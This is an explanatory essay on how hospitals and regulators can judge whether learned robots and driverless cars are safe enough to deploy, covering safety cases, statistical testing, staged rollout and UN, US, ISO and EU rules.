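Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but didn't include them in the paper. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the company examines the right things, but not whether the results were good enough. The paper appeared about three months before the software release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Obeying traffic law was already one of the criteria, but the public can't tell whether the tests missed the fault or the target was too lenient.

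### Can a company argue fairly about its own robot?

A team trying to show that a robot is safe tends to notice the evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan. The official review called the aircraft's safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias.

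The usual way to counter confirmation bias in a safety case is to have people argue the other side. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic search for defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) and describes a "countercase", which argues that the system is *not* safe. This helps, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that the search depends on analysts' judgement and creativity, so confirmation bias can affect it too.

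The developer usually pays the people who write the safety case. At Waymo, they are separate from the people who run the safety methods, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. That should catch what one team misses, but everyone still works for a company that wants to release its product. The hospital could hire its own reviewer, with access to the raw results and the right to choose some of the tests without telling the manufacturer.

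Critics also question whether safety cases reduce accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who reviewed her paper, called this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling would be dangerous under any rules, so her comparison can't show what effect safety cases have. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, reject some objections but accept confirmation bias as a credible one.

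There is no agreed threshold for deployment. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that its industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment, and Favarò and colleagues say that companies and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Until there is an agreed threshold, a hospital has to set its own.

### How much risk is acceptable?

One principle is that a robot should be no more dangerous than a competent person doing the same job. Another is that it should pose no unreasonable risk, which also takes into account who gets hurt and how. A third, common in British safety practice, is that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth.

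Suppose the hospital somehow knew these injury rates exactly:

| Injuries per million handovers | Patients with a tremor (10% of handovers) | Other patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 40 | 17.8 | 20 |
| Robot | 80 | 2.2 | 10 |

The robot injures half as many people as the nurses do, so it passes the comparison with a competent human. But it doubles the risk for patients with tremors, and the hospital could reasonably find that unacceptable, particularly if nurses could keep serving those patients.

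Suppose a $200 grip sensor would prevent half of the injuries the robot causes. Without the sensors, fifty robots making 100 handovers each a day would injure about 18 people a year. Fitting all 50 would cost $10,000 and prevent about nine injuries a year, so the hospital should buy the sensors even though the robot is already safer than a nurse. But if no affordable safeguard were left, the same principle could allow a robot more dangerous than a nurse, unless the hospital also set an upper limit on risk.

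After choosing a principle for accepting risk, the hospital still has to choose a benchmark. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, each of the standard justifications for accepting a risk involves comparing it with something, such as accident statistics or an established system. The limit would differ depending on whether the robot is compared with the average nurse, the best nurse or a nurse at the end of a double shift. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) also distinguishes global criteria from criteria for particular scenarios. The hospital needs both, because a global limit alone would hide the risk to patients with tremors.

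### Why the hospital can't finish counting before release

Suppose the hospital will accept at most one injury in 100,000 handovers. By the 3/n rule, it needs 300,000 handovers without an injury to be 95 percent confident that the robot meets this target. Fifty robots making 100 handovers each a day would take 60 days, but they would be in full service with patients during that time, and the hospital is still deciding whether to allow that.

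Testing 300,000 handovers in a mock ward with ten robots would take 300 days and require a volunteer for each handover. The test would have to start again whenever the developer changed the policy, and it would still provide little evidence about frail or confused patients. Even a robot ten times safer than the target would have only a 74 percent chance of completing all the handovers without an injury.

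The hospital could realistically run 10,000 handovers in the mock ward, which would take ten days. If nobody is hurt, the injury rate with volunteers is probably below one in 3,300 handovers. That limit is 30 times higher than the one the hospital wants to establish before deployment.

### Releasing the robot in stages

The hospital can collect the missing evidence in service while limiting the harm if the robot turns out to be worse than expected. It might keep the arm below 0.25 m/s, cap its force and ban hot drinks throughout the following plan:

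| Stage | Who receives items | Supervision | Handovers a day | Days | Expected injuries a day if the rate is 1 in 3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | Attendant within reach | 200 | 15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Consenting patients | Attendant in the room | 1,000 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 3 | All eligible patients | Remote, with a nurse nearby | 5,000 | 54 | 1.5 |

Stages 2 and 3 add up to 300,000 handovers to patients. The last column shows why the hospital shouldn't begin with all 50 robots. If a nurse finds a bruise a day after the robot caused it, a bad robot would by then have injured one or two more people in stage 3, but probably nobody else in stage 1.

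The hospital should write its stopping rules before the first handover. Any injury that needs treatment should stop every robot, since they all run the same software. If the robots injure someone in one of every 3,300 handovers, they would injure about 90 people over 300,000 handovers without this rule. The rule would usually limit that to one person, plus any others hurt before the alarm.

A stop is a reason to investigate, not proof that the robot is unsafe. Even a robot that just meets the target has a 26 percent chance of injuring someone in stage 2. If the investigation finds no fault, the hospital could allow one injury and extend the count to about 470,000. The original plan should include this option, because it raises the risk of approving a robot right at the limit from 5 to nearly 8 percent.

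The hospital can also use warning signs, such as hard contacts, to decide when to stop, because they are more common than injuries. If one hard contact in 100 causes an injury, the target allows one hard contact in every 1,000 handovers, and the 3,000 handovers to staff would probably reveal a rate well above that. But the hospital can't check the assumed ratio of injuries to hard contacts until people get hurt.

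Supervision makes the early stages safer but their results harder to use. If an attendant catches a falling cup that would probably have injured someone, the hospital should count it as an injury, because nobody will be there to catch it in stage 3. The hospital would also need new evidence to raise the arm's speed later, because a faster arm hits harder.

### What the first patients risk

If the robot only just meets the target, a patient who takes 30 items from it during a stay has a 0.03 percent chance of injury. At the start of stage 2, the hospital can't rule out a rate of one injury per 3,300 items, which would make that chance 0.9 percent. The first patients accept this uncertainty, but what the hospital learns mostly benefits later patients.

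*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) argues against using phased deployment of driverless cars as a safety test, because "safety testing" without a driver is itself unsafe. The objection applies to the ward robot if the hospital has no good reason to expect the robot to be safe and is deploying it to find out. The objection is weaker if the hospital already has a strong safety case and deploys the robot in stages to limit the damage if that case is wrong.

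Either way, the hospital should tell the first patients that the robot's injury rate is uncertain, let them choose a nurse instead without a longer wait, and compensate them for any harm. Starting with the sturdiest patients would lower the early risk, but frail patients would then first use the robots in stage 3, when the robots are busiest and supervision is lightest. A separate small stage for frail patients would be safer.

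### Using what the hospital already knows

The 3/n rule uses only the number of trials. But even before the robot is tested with patients, an engineer who knows that a mechanical clutch limits the arm's force has reason to expect few crushed hands. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge, called the *prior*, with the results of trials. The standard version requires a probability for every possible injury rate, and nobody can justify all of them. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and assumes the worst case for everything else.

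Suppose the hospital has good evidence for being 90 percent confident that the injury rate is at most one in 10 million, 100 times better than its target. Let θ be this confidence, ε the rate of one in 10 million and p the target rate of one in 100,000. If the belief is right, the least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly ε. If it is wrong, the least favourable possibility is a rate only just above p, because such a robot is the hardest to tell from one that meets the target. After n harmless handovers:

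odds that the robot meets the target ≈ θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

Prior confidence of 90 percent gives starting odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The exponential therefore has to reach 19/9, which takes about 75,500 handovers. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) give the equivalent example for driverless cars, where the same prior confidence reduces the distance required without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million.

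| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10 million | Harmless handovers needed | Days with 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 297,000 | 59 |
| 80% | 157,000 | 31 |
| 90% | 75,500 | 15 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that a manufacturer could easily abuse the method by declaring itself 95 percent confident, since it would then need no trials. The prior is legitimate only if the hospital's reviewer agrees to it before the count starts and nobody uses the same evidence twice. Ten thousand handovers in a mock ward could not support a belief about a rate of one in 10 million. The clutch might support that belief for crushed hands, but the prior has to cover every kind of injury in the target, and the clutch does not prevent scalds or falls.

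The remaining 10 percent chance that the belief is wrong matters most for the first patient. If the hospital knows nothing else about the robot, it has to allow for one that injures everyone, so the risk on the first handover could be as high as 10 percent. Strigini (2025) proposes adding a weaker backup claim that would hold even if the main one failed. If tests in the mock ward make the hospital practically certain that the rate is below one in 1,000, the risk on the first handover falls to about 0.1 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000, which is still ten times the target.

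Bishop and colleagues also calculate how long a system's past safety can justify continuing to operate it. If the hospital was 92 percent sure at the outset that the robot had no design fault that could injure anyone, then 30,000 harmless handovers in stage 2 would make it 95 percent sure that the next 150,000 would be harmless. Those would take 150 days at the pace of stage 2 but only 30 days in stage 3, so the hospital should review the evidence within 30 days of starting stage 3. But a 92 percent chance of no dangerous fault is plausible only for very simple systems, and in this version of the method a single injury removes all the confidence.

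The records also need to include the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that failure records without types can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The ward robot's log should therefore separate letting go too early, which drops the cup, from letting go too late, which pulls on the patient's arm.

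### Testing again after an update

The 300,000 handovers are evidence about one version of the robot. If the developer updates the policy every month, 50 robots will complete only about 150,000 handovers with each version, so no version will reach 300,000. Bishop and colleagues say assessors can keep using the earlier results if they can show convincingly that the change didn't make the system less safe. Paired trials can show this for common failures such as dropped blankets, but not for injuries that happen once in 100,000 handovers.

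What needs testing again depends on which claims the change affects:

- **New gripper pads:** force, pressure and grip tests, and handovers with wet and heavy objects. The navigation results still hold.
- **New speech software:** instructions in different accents and with background noise, followed by complete deliveries, because a misheard bed number sends the robot to the wrong patient.
- **A retrained policy:** everything the policy controls, including every failure found so far, since training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The update should then go through the stages again, starting with a few robots.

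Developers can reduce this work by keeping the force limiter and emergency stop separate from the learned policy and rarely changing them. Evidence about those parts then stays valid after most updates, as long as the new policy doesn't put them in situations that the old one avoided.

The University of York's *System-level verification* recommends a new safety assessment at least after every major update. It proposes an automatic test that searches for the smallest change in a person's movement that would turn a safe encounter into a collision, but describes the method as still at an early stage.

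### When monitoring refutes the argument

Under UL 4600, the safety case changes as evidence comes in from operation. The hospital should decide in advance which observations would invalidate which claims. If the injury estimate is based on 5 percent of patients using walking frames and the logs show 15 percent, the estimate no longer applies, even if nobody has been hurt. If a patient trips over the robot's charging cable and the hazard list doesn't mention cables, the claim that the list is complete is false.

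Injury counts need a threshold because even safe robots will occasionally cause more injuries than average by chance. If the rate were exactly one injury in 100,000 handovers, 50 robots would cause an average of one every 20 days. The chance of four or more in a given 20 days would be 1.9 percent, so four would be strong evidence against the claim. Over a year of such checks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 29 percent, which is tolerable if an alarm leads to a review.

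Some researchers want to update confidence in each claim automatically. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the example of software that detected 2,334 cones in a test and missed 106. The method converts these counts into 95.6 percent belief in the claim, 4.3 percent disbelief and 0.1 percent uncertainty. That uncertainty reflects only the size of the sample, so the engineers add more for doubts about the quality of the data. They have to judge how much to add. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a safety argument gives trustworthy results in practice. The hospital would do better to act on specific defeaters than to wait for an overall score to fall.

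Once monitoring has shown that a claim in the safety case no longer holds, Hawkins recommends restricting or halting operation if necessary while engineers revise the system and its safety case. The hospital can do this only if it still has enough staff to take over the deliveries. At four minutes a delivery, staff would need 333 hours a day to replace 5,000 robot handovers, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. If the hospital has already cut those shifts, stopping the robots could leave patients without water or blankets, so managers will be under pressure to keep the robots running.

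## What do laws and standards require before a robot enters service?

No law sets a limit on injuries from the ward robot, so a hospital has to set its own. Car makers largely have to do the same, although governments have written far more rules for them. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that agrees vehicle rules adopted two instruments for automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both rely mainly on a safety case from the manufacturer. The United States voted in favour, but it plans to write pass-or-fail driving tests for use at home.

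### The two UN instruments

The forum wrote two texts because countries let cars onto the market in different ways. In the EU, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation comes under a separate agreement, which the US has signed. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), signatories should start the process of adopting all or part of it, but a country that finds it can't need only send the forum its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

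In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to it. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Many of the requirements in these laws and standards apply to the company rather than the car. A manufacturer must run a *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and handling risks from the first design until the cars leave service. Internal and external auditors must examine this system periodically. For example, an auditor could have asked Waymo why it took 38 days after first detecting a car passing a school bus to decide to send out a correction early.

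The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Neither instrument defines that driver in numbers. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea, without presuming that any one approach is best.

When a car is judged against a model human driver, the result can depend on the reaction time the manufacturer chooses for that driver. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and a good driver brakes at 7 m/s². A model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after 24 metres, while one who takes 1.5 seconds needs 35 metres and hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. A car that hit the pedestrian at 25 km/h would fail against the first model and pass against the second. *Operationalization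 of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says that a trustworthy safety case needs good references of this kind, but leaves open how to establish them. It points to studies in which professional driving assessors rate how well people drive.

Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers have to show that each simulator is credible for its intended use, and the authority can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

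After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, report safety-relevant events and fit a recorder that stores data about them. Crashes are too rare to give much early warning, so regulators are also looking at surrogate safety measures, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead and time to collision. In October 2026, the European Commission presented results on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that collects documents on vehicle rules. The gap to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.832 means that the measure rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 83 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to detect that a fleet is getting worse, but not to judge a single encounter.

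### What the authority tests itself

Regulation 185 also provides for confirmatory tests, in which the authority's assessor checks the manufacturer's claims. According to a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the choice of scenarios depends on the driving feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may run them in simulation, within the limits of the simulator. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that SAE, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, proposed wording under which these tests would verify that the manufacturer's own testing was accurate. The assessor could still ask for additional scenarios.

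Assessors who mostly repeat the manufacturer's tests will catch false results but not gaps in the testing. For example, repeating a school-bus test that ended once the car had stopped would not have exposed Waymo's fault.

Regulation 185 also has gaps. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements that have no instructions for assessing them, and instructions for assessing things the regulation doesn't require. Remote assistance is also unsettled. The UK has suggested new rules on what a car should do when the help it expects doesn't arrive, and further work on assistance itself. It is at least as important to consider what happens when an assistant gives a wrong answer, as Waymo's did in Austin.

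### Does approval cover learned decisions?

The UN rules apply whatever technology a car uses, so a car driven by a single neural network must meet the same requirements as one with hand-written planning software. The rules have no special provisions for such networks yet. In October 2026, Japan told the UN working group that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident. It proposed that the group first identify the problems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then change the text. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

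The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through each company's procedures for data, training, testing and updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need to design tests for particular AI products or to approve a model again after each update. Developers would welcome that, because they update their models often. But Waymo had release procedures when an update introduced its school-bus fault, so somebody still has to test each new version.

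### Self-certification in the United States

The US has no federal standard for how an automated car must drive. Its Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. A driverless car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet all of them without anyone outside the company testing how it handles a junction. A car without those controls needs an exemption, because many of the standards were written for cars with a human driver.

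Exemptions have given NHTSA a way to supervise some fleets. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a process in which the agency first authorises the limited operations a vehicle can handle now, and can change the terms as the system develops or problems appear. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis a year for two years under this kind of oversight, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). It is a bit odd that a robotaxi gets this scrutiny for lacking a brake pedal, while an equally autonomous one with a pedal doesn't.

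Otherwise, NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. The agency's follow-up on these and on crashes with driver-assistance systems contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. NHTSA also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, but withdrew it in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). States add their own rules, which allowed California to bar Waymo from its freeways.

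In March 2026, NHTSA announced work on tests of "behavioral competencies", the things a driver has to be able to do. It expects the work to lead to one or more federal standards. By law, such a standard must be practicable and objective, and manufacturers must be able to use its test procedures to check whether their vehicles comply. The US Department of Transportation is also putting $5 million into a three-year partnership with an SAE affiliate to gather data for a national standard. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends. The agency had scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026, but Legal 500's summary of its autumn actions, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), doesn't mention one.

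### Arguments or tests?

Morrison favors fixed tests because a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. NHTSA could also run the published test on any car and compare the result with the standard, without asking the manufacturer for internal records. A safety case can run to thousands of pages, and a reviewer who doubts one of its claims usually needs the company's data to check it.

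Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the Reason Foundation, thinks performance standards are a poor fit for driverless technology at this stage. "There isn't agreement yet on what an appropriate performance standard is," he says in Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026). A safety case can also cover a design that the rules' writers did not foresee. For example, the developer of a car with a new kind of sensor has to explain how the sensor could fail, including in conditions that a fixed test might never create.

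Developers can also train for a fixed test. If NHTSA published 50 scenarios with exact speeds and positions, a developer could add all 50 to its training data. A high score might then mean as little as a high score on the LIBERO benchmark, where two policies failed after small changes to the scene. NHTSA could make training for the test harder by publishing a range for each condition, such as a pedestrian who steps out 20 to 60 metres ahead, and choosing the exact values at random on the day of the test. Manufacturers would still know what their cars had to be able to do. Lawyers would need to determine whether a test with random values is "objective" enough for a federal standard.

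It is also harder to be certain about a driving system than about brakes. A system that mishandles a scenario 5 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance of passing three runs in a row. By the 3/n rule, testers need 300 runs of every scenario without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent. That is easy in a simulator but slow on a test track.

Competence tests and safety cases are best at finding different faults, so a regulator would do well to require both. The tests would set a minimum that any outsider could verify, and the safety case would have to cover everything the tests leave out. A US bill on driverless trucks takes roughly this approach. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, manufacturers would certify their trucks through a safety case that must include a list of competencies, among them recognising school buses and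 stopping safely when the truck leaves the conditions it can handle. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May 2026. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write the standard.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires documents from the manufacturer because the systems are too complex for tests alone. Germany's vehicle authority can approve small series of such vehicles only after the manufacturer has a certificate for its safety management system, according to KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*. In the UK, vehicle approval will be only one step, because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate authorisation,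 operator licensing and supervision in use, as Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation*. China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

### Robots that don't drive on roads

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but not pavement delivery robots. The experts who checked older UN rules for gaps concluded that delivery robots might need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

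Indoors, the main rules are international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding, and EU product law.

| Rule | Robots covered | Who checks | Does it cover learned decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and the workplaces built around them | The manufacturer and the installer, or a certifier they hire | Mostly the stops and limits around them |
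| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch things | The manufacturer, or a certifier it hires | In general terms, with no required success rate |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold in the EU, from 20 January 2027 | Usually the manufacturer | An outside body checks only those that perform a safety function |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, including some safety components of machines | Depends on the product law | Yes, but only for systems that count as high-risk |

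A *safety function* is one whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury, such as an emergency stop, speed limit or force limit. Engineers can test these functions thoroughly because each has a simple job. They often design them to "performance level d", a grade in the standard ISO 13849-1 that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Fifty ward robots running day and night would operate for a total of 438,000 hours a year, so a force limiter of that grade should fail dangerously less than once every two years across the fleet.

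None of this measures how often the robot makes a bad choice. If its policy gives a patient somebody else's drink once in 10,000 handovers, a fleet making 5,000 handovers a day will do so every two days on average. This could happen while every safety function is working perfectly, and the patient might be allergic to the drink.

ISO 10218 divides responsibility between the company that makes the robot and the company that installs it. The installer has to assess the risks of the finished workplace, because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a knife. The 2025 edition also includes the rules on contact with people that used to be in a separate specification. But the standard doesn't apply to healthcare robots or to service robots that the public can reach, so the hospital couldn't rely on it for the ward robot.

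ISO 13482 fits better, unless the manufacturer is selling the robot as a medical device. Its section on wrong decisions requires designers to keep the resulting risk acceptable, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. Designers will often find the second option easier to prove, because they can measure the force of an arm in an afternoon, while showing that a policy rarely chooses the wrong cup takes thousands of trials, and the standard doesn't say how many. ISO has been working on a new edition for service robots more generally.

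Neither standard was written for humanoids. ISO 25785-1, due in 2028, will cover industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until then, humanoid makers have to devise their own fall tests and persuade customers that the tests are adequate. The new standard also won't settle what a hospital should require of a humanoid walking among patients, because it is for industrial robots.

### When the EU requires an outside assessor

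Under the Machinery Regulation, most manufacturers will still assess their own machines, write up the evidence and attach the CE mark. A few categories need an outside assessor, known as a *notified body*. Two of these cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. One is for safety components sold separately. The other is for machines with such systems built in, and the assessor has to examine only those systems.

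If a laser scanner with fixed rules stops the ward robot whenever anything comes within half a metre, and a learned policy decides everything else, the manufacturer can assess the robot itself. A neural network could instead decide from camera images whether a person is in the way and trigger the stop. If that network counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it, but doesn't have to assess the policy that chooses which drink to pick up and how to hold it out.

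Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learned software out of safety functions. This is mostly good, because a fixed rule is much easier to test. However, it also means that even the robots that rely most heavily on learned software may get no outside assessment. The manufacturer must still consider the risks of learned behaviour, because the regulation requires it to keep the robot within its defined task and space and to make it possible to correct the robot at any time, but it judges for itself whether it has done enough.

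People will probably disagree about what "self-evolving" covers. It clearly covers a robot that keeps learning on the ward, but less clearly one whose network the developer trained and froze before the sale, even though a frozen network is just as hard to inspect. A hospital that retrains its robots could take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer didn't plan for the retraining and the retraining creates a hazard that calls for new protective measures.

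The AI Act, as the EU passed it in 2024, uses the same dividing line. AI in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires an outside assessment. Its provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. These duties were to apply to products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to August 2028 at the latest, and lawmakers have since debated whether machinery should come under the Act directly or only under the Machinery Regulation. Under any of these versions, no robot sold in 2026 has had to meet these duties.

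US federal law has no comparable approval step for workplace robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workers safe, and US buyers can write the ISO standards into their contracts.

### Who does the testing, and who pays them?

Developers do most of the testing under all of these rules. They have the raw data, the software and the staff to run thousands of trials, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. The main check on their honesty comes afterwards, through consequences such as recalls, lawsuits and bans. This check works better for cars than for hospital ward robots, because police reports and school bus cameras give outsiders some chance of discovering a fault in a car.

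Paid certifiers include the notified bodies for machinery and the technical services that test vehicles for approval authorities. They are separate companies supervised by public authorities, but the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the certifier, so one known for strictness may lose customers. A manufacturer could also keep trying certifiers until one passes its robot. If a robot has a 30 percent chance of passing each assessment and its maker tries three certifiers without telling them about each other, it has a 66 percent chance of passing at least one. The Machinery Regulation guards against this in the usual examination of a design by requiring the manufacturer to declare that it hasn't applied to another notified body, and by requiring the bodies to tell one another about certificates they refuse.

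Certifiers and manufacturers also help to work out what the rules mean in practice. Government representatives from Canada, France and Japan chair the new UN workshop on applying Regulation 185, and its secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and OICA, which represents car makers. Regulators could hardly write workable tests without the expertise of these groups, or of the SAE affiliate that works with NHTSA. But companies that help to write a test will know its weak points before anyone else does. OOIDA, a US association of independent truckers, asked in March 2026 for "rigorous oversight, not assumptions or unverified assurances from industry", Land Line reports.

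Germany's vehicle authority can refuse an approval, and NHTSA can investigate a fleet and press for a recall. NIST, a public laboratory, only develops ways to measure performance. These public bodies don't sell robots, but they depend on companies for much of their evidence, especially when a test runs in the manufacturer's own simulator. Insurers' researchers and private testing companies can publish results unfavorable to a manufacturer, but they can use only public data or products they can obtain, and nobody is required to act on their findings.

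A hospital that receives a certificate for the ward robot should therefore ask who chose the assessor, which software version the assessor examined, and whether the assessment covered the learned policy or only the stop button, scanner and force limiter.
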